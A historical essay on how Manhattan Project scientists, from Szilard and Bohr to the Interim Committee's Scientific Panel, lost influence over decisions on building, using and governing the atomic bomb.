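# How Manhattan Project scientists lost say over the atomic bomb's use

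## What was the Manhattan Project, and how did its scientists come to work under the Army?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 until the end of 1946, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Physicists, several of them refugees from Hitler's Europe, had proposed the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, but they had trouble interesting the American government in it. By 1944 those physicists worked on government contracts, under rules that forbade them to discuss anything beyond their own tasks. President Franklin Roosevelt had limited atomic policy to a few men, none of them a nuclear physicist.

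People have a say in a decision when they have a recognised part in it, from a right to be heard to a veto. The bomb required decisions about how to build it, whether and how to use it, what scientists could publish about it, and who would govern atomic energy afterwards, both at home and between nations. A scientist could have a large say in one of these decisions and none in another. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had enormous influence over how it was built, but this did not give him a vote on the other decisions.

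### The physics and the plants

A uranium nucleus struck by a neutron can split into two smaller nuclei and release energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this process, called fission, in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. A single fission releases far too little energy to matter, but it also releases neutrons. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the result is a chain reaction in which the number of fissions grows with every round. If each fission causes two more, the eightieth round alone splits about 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium, and the whole process takes a tiny fraction of a second. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that would produce one.

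The main difficulty in building an atomic bomb was obtaining the material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb can use, and chemical methods cannot separate it from the rest because the two kinds are chemically identical. The alternative is plutonium, which forms from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor and can be extracted chemically. The Americans pursued both. Physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), led by Arthur Compton, designed reactors. Huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

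The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 money, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Oak Ridge accounted for 60% of that, Hanford 20% and Los Alamos 4%. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and because turnover was high, about half a million people worked on it in total. Between 6,000 and 10,000 were scientists, and scientific work accounted for about 8% of the total cost.

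So the scientists were a small and cheap part of a construction project, but more money could not easily have increased their number. Ord points out that no country could have found many more first-rate scientists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the finished bomb. Their scarcity gave them bargaining power, which they occasionally used.

### The physicists censor themselves

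Physicists were the first to keep the subject secret. Szilard told few people about his chain reaction, and he assigned his British patent application to the Navy so that it would stay secret. When news of fission reached the United States in January 1939, he tried to persuade the scientists most likely to see its implications to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist then working in New York, agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not, and his team published in *Nature* in March and April. In the second paper they reported how many neutrons each fission released, which was enough for a chain reaction. A week later, on 29 April 1939, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project under their war office followed at once.

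The ban worked better after that. Szilard got Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor (slow neutrons split uranium more readily), and he got another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a paper on the idea of a plutonium bomb. German physicists mismeasured graphite, never found their mistake, and relied on scarce heavy water from Norway for their reactor work. The ban may not explain their failure, because Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and nobody in Germany appears to have noticed. The ban also alerted the Soviets, who saw well-known names vanish from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

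Some scientists resisted simply because they wanted to publish their own discoveries. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whom the others regarded almost as a father, objected on principle because he thought science had to stay open and stand above national quarrels.

At this stage, physicists decided what to publish. Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results and faced no penalty. The government's role grew quickly. Under a new patent secrecy law, which Picker (2014) notes took effect on 1 July 1940, the Commissioner of Patents could forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their own applications. Officials then began routinely blocking publication of important atomic results, partly because Szilard had urged them to. The secrecy he had asked of colleagues as a favour became a condition of work, and after the war Congress made it law for the whole field under the name Restricted Data.

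### Money from Washington

The physicists wanted the state's help because they thought they were in a race. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by Szilard, warning Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. The President received it in October and set up an advisory committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's account of the project, lists Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller among those at the committee's first meeting on 21 October 1939. In its report to Roosevelt, the committee mentioned a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide.

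The people who wanted the bomb took part in the meetings, but very little came of it. Over the next three years the government spent about $15 million, less than a hundredth of what it would spend in the three years after. British scientists worked out that a bomb was feasible and sent over their report, which Briggs filed away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. He took the results to Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, and the two pressed the case in Washington.

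By then Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, was in charge. He ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that contracted war research to universities and companies. On 9 October 1941 he briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to begin production without further presidential approval.

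Roosevelt also confined policy discussions to what became known as the Top Policy Group: Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Roosevelt instructed Bush to take uranium research away from the National Defense Research Committee, the wider body of scientists that had been overseeing it, and Bush did so. In the *Bush-FDR Letter* of 9 March, Bush (1942) wrote that the five were responsible for general policy and international relations, while the technical side was "in the hands of a group of notable physicists, chemists, and engineers".

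This was the most important step, and it came before the United States had entered the war and eight months before the Army took over. The physicists had never had a vote. Until then they had relied on informal access through occasional meetings and letters, and the new arrangement gave them no regular way to be heard on anything except technique. The inner group included two civilians from the world of science, and one of them advised Roosevelt in that same March letter to turn the whole matter over to the War Department once production plants were in sight.

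Fear of a German bomb left the scientists little inclined to negotiate over who would be in charge later. Its influence is easy to underrate because the fear was mistaken. The German leadership decided in 1942 against a full programme, and the essay *Are you really in a race?* even argues that the physicists' campaign brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, though that figure is a guess about what would have happened without the wartime project. But the fear was real, and officials shared it. As late as August 1943, Groves was telling his superiors that the Germans might have a bomb in time to use it in the war.

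### The Army takes over

The programme moved from OSRD to the War Department in June 1942. In September the Army put it under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had been overseeing the Pentagon's construction, and it received the highest priority for scarce materials. A small Military Policy Committee, chaired by Bush, oversaw Groves. In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked Wallace, Stimson and Marshall that December for at least $315 million, about twenty times what had been spent so far. The report left the post-war international side of the subject for the President to settle "at the appropriate time".

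Groves thought no one had been running the programme he inherited. Asked years later who had made the big decisions before him, he answered "Nobody, nobody", in an interview published by the oral-history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project. A committee had been in charge, and he had no patience with committees. He recalled that on his first visit to the Met Lab, the physicists were pursuing four or five ways of cooling a reactor. After an hour with Szilard, he had ruled out all but two and more or less settled on helium. Engineers from DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, later studied the question properly and went back to water. Groves's rule was to settle any question that would delay the bomb if left open, however little anyone knew.

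Groves also recalled Conant warning him that he would have trouble with Szilard, who wanted the project handed to the scientists and resented Bush and Conant because they were not nuclear physicists. This recollection fits what Szilard wrote at the time, although Groves was an old man remembering someone he detested, and Szilard's case was better than Groves allowed. Szilard (1944) gave Compton an example in a March memorandum. Compton had just asked him whether a liquid alloy of lead and bismuth could safely touch beryllium. Szilard had asked a colleague the same question in November, and the colleague had replied that his orders were to concentrate on water cooling, so he could spare nobody to find out. Szilard was willing to let directives govern 90% of the laboratory's effort, but he wanted the rest left free for questions that would matter next.

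Some of this began before the Army took over. In January 1942, when OSRD was still in charge, Compton decided to gather the reactor work at Chicago, his own university. In a draft letter kept among his papers, Szilard complained that Compton had not consulted the steering committee and that the decision took Fermi, Wigner and him completely by surprise. He would gladly have left the final choice to Compton after a discussion. He also wrote that neither he nor Fermi, whom Compton had just appointed to coordinate the research, had clearance for the uranium programme as a whole, and that Bush and Conant apparently could do nothing about it.

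### What the state held

Most project scientists never joined the Army, and the government's control over them began with contracts. When the Army formed the Manhattan District, the engineer command that gave the project its name, it took over most of OSRD's research contracts or replaced them with its own. The Army signed contracts with universities, which in turn signed agreements with the scientists. Szilard's agreement with the Met Lab, which survives among papers from the United States Engineer Office (1944), employed him as a chief physicist at $950 a month. He had to devote his entire time to the laboratory, follow federal rules on disclosure, and sign over every invention he made on the job. The laboratory could dismiss him at once for incompetence, for breaking a rule, or for "conduct inimical to the interests of the United States Government". It could also let him go on a month's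 notice if the work ended.

The government also owned the plants, the uranium and plutonium, and even the towns. According to Picker, Stimson's public statement after Hiroshima listed Oak Ridge, with 78,000 inhabitants, and Richland, beside Hanford, with 17,000, as towns the government owned and operated. A physicist who quit took only his knowledge with him, which was not enough to build a bomb or to keep the Army from finishing one.

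Workers needed clearance to join the project, and under compartmentalisation each learned only what the job required and could not discuss anything beyond it. The Army defended compartmentalisation as protection against spies, but it also left people with doubts about the bomb's purpose no permitted way to compare them with colleagues at another site. Szilard fought the rule openly, and in October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Groves held the letter back only because of a hasty telegram from Compton, and he kept Szilard under surveillance instead. Early in 1944 Szilard was still preparing for a long talk with Bush. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that inherited the project, later listed the parts of his draft when it reviewed them for secrecy, including "The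 Exclusion Principle", a pun on a physics term, and "Rule by Directives".

A single sheet of minutes from the Military Policy Committee (1943) shows how the project's overseers saw these matters. On 13 August 1943, with Bush, Conant, an admiral, a general and Groves present, the committee briefly discussed an appeal to the White House by Irving Lowen, a physicist who spoke for "certain dissatisfied elements in the Chicago Laboratory". It heard about a union's attempts to organise staff at the University of California, and did not expect the Army to object openly. It also learned that Los Alamos had begun letting people vouch for one another, because so many of those it needed could not get proper clearance. The committee agreed to buy Szilard's patents.

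### The patent lever

According to the Army's own history, Manhattan District (1946), Roosevelt directed in the summer of 1942 that the project be controlled through patents as far as possible. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. Until then, many OSRD contracts had let the contractor keep the title to an invention and give the government a licence. Under the new clause, a government officer alone decided who got which rights. Lawyers renegotiated the old contracts so that the changes applied from the original dates.

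By the end of 1946 the project's patent office had logged more than 5,600 inventions and prepared some 2,100 secret applications, according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. He describes the aim as legal ownership of the entire field. Part of the purpose was to keep any scientist or contractor from using a patent to influence atomic policy. A radio report carried by the public broadcaster WVIA (2008) gives the same motive, along with a fear that an outsider might file first. In the abstract of *Patenting the bomb*, Wellerstein calls the scheme an ad hoc attempt at legal control. That seems right, since no law on atomic energy existed in 1942 and Bush's lawyers already understood patents.

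Szilard and Fermi had worked out the essentials of a reactor before November 1940, outside the new clauses, so the government did not automatically own their invention. According to Wellerstein, Szilard hoped to use his ownership to gain more influence over how the project was run. According to the radio report, he wanted money. He could have wanted both, and the documents on the sale are mostly about money. Groves told him to choose between his patents and his place in the project. His employment was suspended on 4 August 1943 until the patents were settled, according to an archive caption in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project*.

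Nine days later the committee's members estimated that Szilard would sell his patents for about $25,000, and agreed to buy them "for reasons of security". They thought a court might well overturn the patents, but only after a long case. They also considered the other scientists' morale, and judged the sum "sufficient and yet not too much to excite dissatisfaction". The minute does not explain why a long case would endanger security, but presumably a lawsuit over who invented the reactor would have meant describing it to people without clearance. If so, Szilard's leverage came from the secrecy and had little to do with the strength of his claim.

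He got less than the committee had expected to pay. The contract, dated 1 December 1943, gave him $15,417.60, a little over sixteen months of his Met Lab salary. He gained no part in running the project. In 1955 he complained that officials had pressured him into the deal. The Atomic Energy Commission answered that the talks had been long, that he had had his own lawyer, and that it would do nothing further. The patent application named on the contract's cover sheet was for a way of testing graphite, with Fermi as co-inventor. The government eventually abandoned the application.

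Others did better under the same system. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done its basic work on plutonium before it had an OSRD contract, and in 1955 the inventors received $100,000 each. General Electric held out for a clause that let it keep the title to inventions of no importance to the project, and got it for a time. A large company that the Army needed could negotiate its terms. But neither the company nor the chemists gained any control over what the government did with the bomb.

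### Where scientists bargained, and where one left

Los Alamos is the best example of scientists getting their way. Groves and Conant first planned it as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer was ready to take a commission. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists he badly wanted to recruit from wartime radar work, would not accept that. In February 1943 Groves and Conant gave way and agreed that the laboratory would be civilian during its experimental stage and become military later. That change never happened. The University of California held the contract, and the scientists remained civilians on a fenced Army site.

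The vouching system was a similar concession, and it lasted as long as the Army needed the scientists. In November 1946, with the bomb built, Groves wrote to the incoming head of the Atomic Energy Commission that he had knowingly cleared people of doubtful loyalty because their skills were vital. He now saw no reason why the commission could not get rid of them. The letter appears in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), which treats it mainly as Groves covering himself. Whatever his motive, he openly tied these people's clearances to the project's need for their skills.

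Scientists could also leave, and one is known to have left Los Alamos over the purpose of the work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, had joined to forestall a German bomb. By his own account, written forty years later and reproduced in *Rotblat Account*, he heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the project's secrets. The charge failed because some of the conversations in the file were easy to disprove, but Rotblat still had to promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

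Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, whose argument Wellerstein reports, thinks he was partly pushed to leave. The British were arguing with Groves over French scientists on the project, and removing the non-British members of their own team, such as a Pole who would not change his nationality, simplified the dispute. It is also odd that a man so shocked in March did not leave sooner. Rotblat told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he had doubted the German threat from his first weeks at Los Alamos, but had stayed in case the Germans found a short cut. He probably had his own reasons for leaving and was also partly pushed. His departure changed nothing inside the laboratory, because the people who might have followed him did not know his reasons.

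Before he left the project, Rotblat asked some of his colleagues why they were staying, and he asked others much later. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work and would join the debate about its use after the test. Some expected it to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used.

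### Bohr goes to the top

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the project as an adviser. He expected an arms race between East and West after the war, and he wanted the Allies to raise the subject with other countries, including the Soviet Union, while an agreement on control was still possible. In 1944 he took his case to both Winston Churchill and Roosevelt. The Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, a friend of the President's who was not supposed to know about the bomb, helped arrange the meeting with Roosevelt.

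The two leaders rejected the idea at Roosevelt's house at Hyde Park that September. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) wrote that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) In the same paragraph they agreed that the finished bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against the Japanese. In the last paragraph they called for enquiries into Bohr, to make sure that he was leaking nothing to the Russians. Bohr had got further than any other scientist who wanted a say in how the world would govern the bomb.

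A few days later Roosevelt called Bush in and asked how far Bohr could be trusted. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Bush and Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell both spoke up for Bohr. Bush also told the President that a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists had gone outside the project to press their ideas, and that he had seen no recent sign of more. Scientific opinion was meant to reach the President through Bush, but he did not have a clear account of what Bohr, the best-known scientist on the project, wanted. He thought Bohr's proposal involved threatening Germany with the bomb and keeping the peace through an Anglo-American monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Roosevelt and Churchill had just turned down.

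Bush did not think he had much standing either. At the same meeting, Roosevelt wondered aloud whether to use the bomb on Japan or only threaten to use it after a full-scale test in America. Bush replied that the question needed careful discussion but could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. The next day, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) wrote that he and Conant were there to advise on technical matters and the wartime handling of the project. He added that they were not the President's normal advisers on international relations or the post-war world, and that Roosevelt had not asked them to be. Bush was still alarmed, and two days later, in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he described telling Stimson that Roosevelt seemed to have reached an agreement with Churchill on post-war atomic relations without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject.

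After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials could find no authenticated text of the Hyde Park agreement. Even Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy, which came with Churchill's note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Bush and Conant had sent Stimson their ideas on post-war control in September 1944, but he did not set up a body to consider such questions, the Interim Committee, until May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test.

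## What did the scientists who advised the government recommend?

Three of the eight men on Stimson's Interim Committee were scientists: Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, a physicist who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the brother of Arthur Compton at the Met Lab. Four physicists from the project, Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. So a few scientists did have a say over the bomb's use, in that officials asked for their views, and they supported an attack on Japan. The only committee member who later dissented was a Navy Department official.

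By the time the panel gave its opinion in June 1945, other scientists had already helped the Army to choose cities.

### Picking the targets

Groves had formed a Target Committee of officers and scientists that spring. It met for the second time on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer presented the agenda. Four officers and eight scientists attended the first session, among them Oppenheimer, the mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, joined them for one item (Target Committee, 1945).

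Much of the talk was about engineering. The bomb was to explode in the air. Exploding too high was worse than exploding too low, because an error of 14% above the best height would shrink the damaged area by a quarter, while it would take an error of 40% below to do the same. The best height depended on the bomb's power, which nobody knew. The planners allowed for the equivalent of 5,000 or 15,000 tons of high explosive from the uranium bomb, and for 700, 2,000 or 5,000 tons from the plutonium bomb. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki exploded with a force of about 21,000 tons.

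Dr Stearns had surveyed the possible targets. He looked for important ones in urban areas more than three miles across, which a blast could damage effectively and which the air force was unlikely to attack before August. Groves later explained that he wanted the last condition so that he could measure the bomb's effects accurately. Stearns had a list of five places that the air force was willing to reserve.

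| Target | Grade | Points noted at the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto | AA | A million people; the former capital; an intellectual centre, whose people could better grasp what the weapon meant |
| Hiroshima | AA | An army depot and port; nearby hills might focus the blast; its rivers made it a poor target for fire bombs |
| Yokohama | A | Factories, docks and refineries, so far untouched, but with heavy anti-aircraft defences |
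| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, with a built-up area around it |
| Niigata | B | A port of growing importance, with refineries and machine-tool works |

Those present recommended the first four targets. They wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan and a first use "sufficiently spectacular" for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. They agreed that any small, strictly military target should lie inside a much larger area vulnerable to the blast, in case the crew missed. They also considered sending bombers to start fires the next day, since the first explosion would probably have paralysed the city's firefighters. They decided not to recommend the Emperor's palace and left any attack on it to the authorities on military policy, but they still wanted to find out how well the bomb would work against it. This was the only choice of target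 they left to others.

The scientists at that meeting helped decide how to use the bomb. As far as the summary shows, nobody there asked whether to use it on a city at all. Stimson also overruled them by refusing to have Kyoto bombed, because of its history and culture, and Nagasaki eventually took its place.

The summary doesn't give Stearns's first name or initials, but he was probably J. C. Stearns, who in June sat on the committee of Chicago scientists that wrote the Franck Report. If so, a month after surveying the cities, he signed a report that argued for demonstrating the bomb before attacking any of them.

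### What Stimson wanted from his committee

Stimson proposed the Interim Committee to Truman on 25 April, and Truman approved it. Stimson chaired it. His special assistant on the project, the insurance company president George Harrison, presided when Stimson was away. James Byrnes, who held no office at the time but soon became Secretary of State, was Truman's personal representative. The other officials were Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, and William Clayton, an Assistant Secretary of State. Marshall and Groves attended some meetings but were not members. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes from eight meetings between 9 May and 19 July.

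It is unclear how much Stimson wanted the committee's opinion on using the bomb. Its official brief, given in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research, development and legislation, but did not mention use. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, told Johnson in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990) that Stimson did not ask the members about use because he thought that he and Marshall should advise the President on it. However, the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* lists the proper use of atomic weapons among the subjects on which the committee had to make recommendations.

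The committee did make recommendations on use, so Arneson's recollection, 44 years later, must be incomplete. But Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had reached the same conclusions independently. Groves thought the committee existed mainly to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made such decisions alone, and only secondarily to give advice.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the government wanted the Scientific Panel's four physicists for their expertise but also hoped to calm discontent in the laboratories. The museum's examples of discontent, the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, both came after the panel was in place. The explanation is still plausible, because groups at the Met Lab had been questioning the bomb's use since early in the year. Panel members were allowed to tell their colleagues that the committee had met and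 had given them "complete freedom to present their views on any phase of the subject". The laboratories had not elected them, and they were not obliged to represent anyone else's opinions.

### The meetings of 31 May and 1 June

The panel joined the committee on 31 May for the fullest discussion of the bomb that scientists and senior officials had yet held. Oppenheimer proposed a free exchange of information between countries on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Lawrence wanted the United States to build up a sizeable stockpile of bombs. Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test. (The museum dates this exchange to 9 May, but it probably took place on 31 May, when the panel was present.)

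The members wanted the attack to have the greatest psychological effect. According to the minutes quoted in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of government documents, they agreed with Conant's suggestion that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. His description is hard to disagree with, because although the factory gave the attack a military purpose, everyone present knew that families lived in the houses, and the committee had chosen the combination for its effect on the Japanese who survived.

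Two days earlier Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had also voiced some unease, telling John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, that "opprobrium" might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb. This suggests that he worried more about the choice of target than some of the scientists did.

The notes of 31 May also have an item on "undesirable scientists". Groves complained that people of doubtful discretion and loyalty had troubled the project from the beginning. The committee agreed to remove them, but only after the attack, or at least after the test. Groves reasoned the same way in his November 1946 letter about clearances.

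Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard. In the letters that make up *Groves Seeks Evidence* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), he consulted Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, who had advised Churchill on the bomb. Cherwell's answer cannot have helped him much. He recalled that Szilard complained about compartmentalisation and repeatedly expressed anxiety about the future of the world, but he thought Szilard's security was "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss even a point that arose from their earlier work at Oxford, saying that he now worked for the American government.

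On 1 June the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, the companies that had built and run much of the project. They strengthened the committee's belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production plants. The committee then agreed to advise Stimson that, although the final choice of target was essentially a military decision, the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning.

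Stimson passed this on to Truman on 6 June. According to Burr, Stimson also told the President at that meeting that he had doubts about bombing whole areas of cities. He worried about the country's reputation and about finding targets for the atomic bomb if the air force kept destroying them.

### The Scientific Panel's report of 16 June

According to the Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, Arthur Compton believed that scientists should take part in the decision. He briefed the Met Lab's staff on 2 June, the Franck Report followed within days, and Compton forwarded it to Stimson on 12 June. An Army history first printed in Foreign Affairs (1957) describes Stimson referring the Chicago scientists' views to the panel. So the panel took up the question after the committee had made its recommendation and Stimson had delivered it to Truman. The panel's four physicists could still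 have caused trouble by disagreeing with the recommendation, but they were no longer helping to form it.

The panel's answer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), has an opening paragraph and three numbered ones. Only Oppenheimer signed it, on the panel's behalf.

The scientists begin by noting that they have been asked to comment on the "initial use" of the weapon, and they accept that there will be one. They want it to improve international relations, and they recognise an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives in the war with Japan. By the third sentence, they have treated the question of whether the United States should use the bomb at all as settled.

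The first numbered paragraph of the report contains the part people remember least, the only proposal introduced with the words "we recommend". Before using the bomb, the United States should tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might have them ready during the war, and should invite suggestions on how to cooperate. This was a bold request, and closer to what Bohr had wanted in 1944 than anything Roosevelt had accepted.

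In the second paragraph, the panel reports that its scientific colleagues disagree. Some favour a "purely technical demonstration". They want to outlaw atomic weapons and fear that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others stress the chance to save American lives, and expect military use to improve international prospects because they care more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel is "closer to these latter views".

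The panel's summary fairly told Stimson that the scientists disagreed, but it made the disagreement look simpler than it was. The Chicago committee had been willing to consider an attack if Japan rejected an ultimatum after a demonstration and the other Allied nations consented. The panel also didn't indicate how many scientists held each view. And it contrasted preventing war with eliminating a weapon, which made its own side's aim sound larger, although the Chicago scientists wanted to control the weapon because they feared an arms race and another war.

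The panel's key finding was that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The physicists were reporting only that they had not thought of a demonstration that would probably work, without showing that none could. They judged demonstrations by whether one would end the war by itself, and did not consider whether one might be worth trying before an attack. They gave no reasons and described no scheme that they had examined. They also did not discuss a warning, which their conclusion did not rule out, since an attack on a military target after a warning would still have been direct military use.

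The panel had little basis for judging what would make Japan surrender, as Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 testimony quoted in Foreign Affairs: "We didn't know beans about the military situation." He said they did not know whether the Japanese might surrender for other reasons or whether an invasion was inevitable. They could judge better than others whether the bomb would work and how an explosion would look, but the report addresses neither point.

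In the last paragraph, the four write that as "scientific men" they have no "proprietary rights" in these general questions. They say they are among the few citizens who have had occasion to think carefully about the problems, but they claim no "special competence" in solving the political, social and military ones.

The scientists made "no claim to special competence". The disclaimer was modest, and sound as a democratic principle, since nobody had elected them. But it is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph, in which they judged what would and would not end a war. Without such competence, they could no more rule out a demonstration than recommend one. The disclaimer also weakened the case of their colleagues in Chicago, who were asking officials to listen to scientists on these questions.

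The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and repeated its earlier advice that the bomb be used at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a war plant among other buildings. It followed part of the panel's first paragraph in recommending that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming conference in Potsdam. Truman gave Stalin only a hint there. The committee also wanted to cancel a clause in a wartime agreement that required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb on anyone else. The clause gave Britain a veto on paper, which no scientist ever had. Arneson told Johnson that the British gave their consent on 4 July.

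### The case against a demonstration

The committee had heard the idea of a demonstration before the Franck Report arrived. Lawrence suggested on 31 May that exploding a bomb harmlessly in front of witnesses might persuade the Japanese to surrender. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*, the group discussed this over lunch and rejected it. The meeting notes show one hour between the morning and afternoon sessions, so the discussion was probably short.

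One fear was that the bomb would fail. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, his public defence of the bombing, argued that nothing would have done more damage than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. In May this was a serious risk, at least for the plutonium bomb. The Target Committee had allowed for an explosion of only 700 tons, a thirtieth of what the Nagasaki bomb produced. The successful test in New Mexico on 16 July, three weeks before Hiroshima, removed most of the doubt about that design. Foreign Affairs points out that the test did not prove a bomb would explode after falling from an aircraft, but a demonstration bomb could have been set off on a tower, as the test bomb was.

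The new information does not seem to have changed the committee's priorities. When the Interim Committee (1945) met three days after the test, the first item on its agenda was a memorandum asking the panel to study future research, and lawyers attended for the committee's work on legislation.

Byrnes feared that the Japanese would move American prisoners of war to the site, and others at the lunch thought the Japanese might shoot down the plane. Both objections apply only if the United States announced a place in Japan beforehand, not to an explosion in an American desert or on an island that American forces held. Marshall had the idea of inviting Soviet scientists to the test, so foreign witnesses on American soil were conceivable, although bringing over Japanese ones in wartime would have been much harder.

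Another practical problem with a demonstration over Japan was that the Americans could hardly have promised observers a particular day. The Target Committee wanted the crew to see the target, and required a bomb that could stay ready for at least three weeks while the crew waited for clear weather.

The shortage of bombs was a better objection to a demonstration. Only two would be ready by August, and Groves estimated that it would take two to end the war. If one were used in a demonstration, the main effect would have been a delay until the next bomb was ready. The invasion of Japan was not due to begin until 1 November, but people were dying every day, so even a few weeks' delay mattered.

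The remaining objection was that a demonstration would give away the surprise without frightening Japan's leaders enough. Japan did not surrender immediately even after the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The Emperor made his decisions at conferences on 9 and 14 August, after the Soviet Union had entered the war, and the second bomb fell on Nagasaki on the 9th. Since the destruction of a city did not bring an immediate surrender, a harmless explosion probably would not have either, and the panel may well have been right about how Japan's leaders would react.

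A demonstration may still have been worth trying. If it had failed, the United States could have attacked afterwards, with one bomb fewer and less surprise. The objections were strong against an announced explosion over Japan but much weaker against one held elsewhere. There is no sign in the panel's report or the accounts of the lunch that anyone compared the two in detail.

### Bard's dissent

Bard had joined the committee's unanimous recommendation of 1 June, but he dissented from the part about warning in a memorandum to Stimson on 27 June, *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* ("S-1" was the American code name). Bard (1945) wrote that he had felt this way ever since he had been in touch with the project. He proposed giving Japan some preliminary warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. His main reasons were America's position as a great humanitarian nation and its people's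 sense of fair play.

He had also come to feel that the Japanese government might be looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China after the Potsdam conference. They could explain Russia's position, tell the Japanese something about the bomb, and offer whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the Emperor and Japan's treatment after surrender.

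Bard was as uncertain as the panel about whether an alternative would work, and he did not think anyone in the United States could estimate the chances with much confidence. But the panel had treated the lack of a promising demonstration as a reason to go ahead with military use. Bard thought the uncertainty was a reason to try something else first, because he saw little to lose. "The only way to find out is to try it out," he wrote. He may have underestimated the risk that Japan's military leaders would take an offer to discuss terms as a sign of weakness. Officials in Washington were raising much the same objection to any softening of the demand for unconditional surrender.

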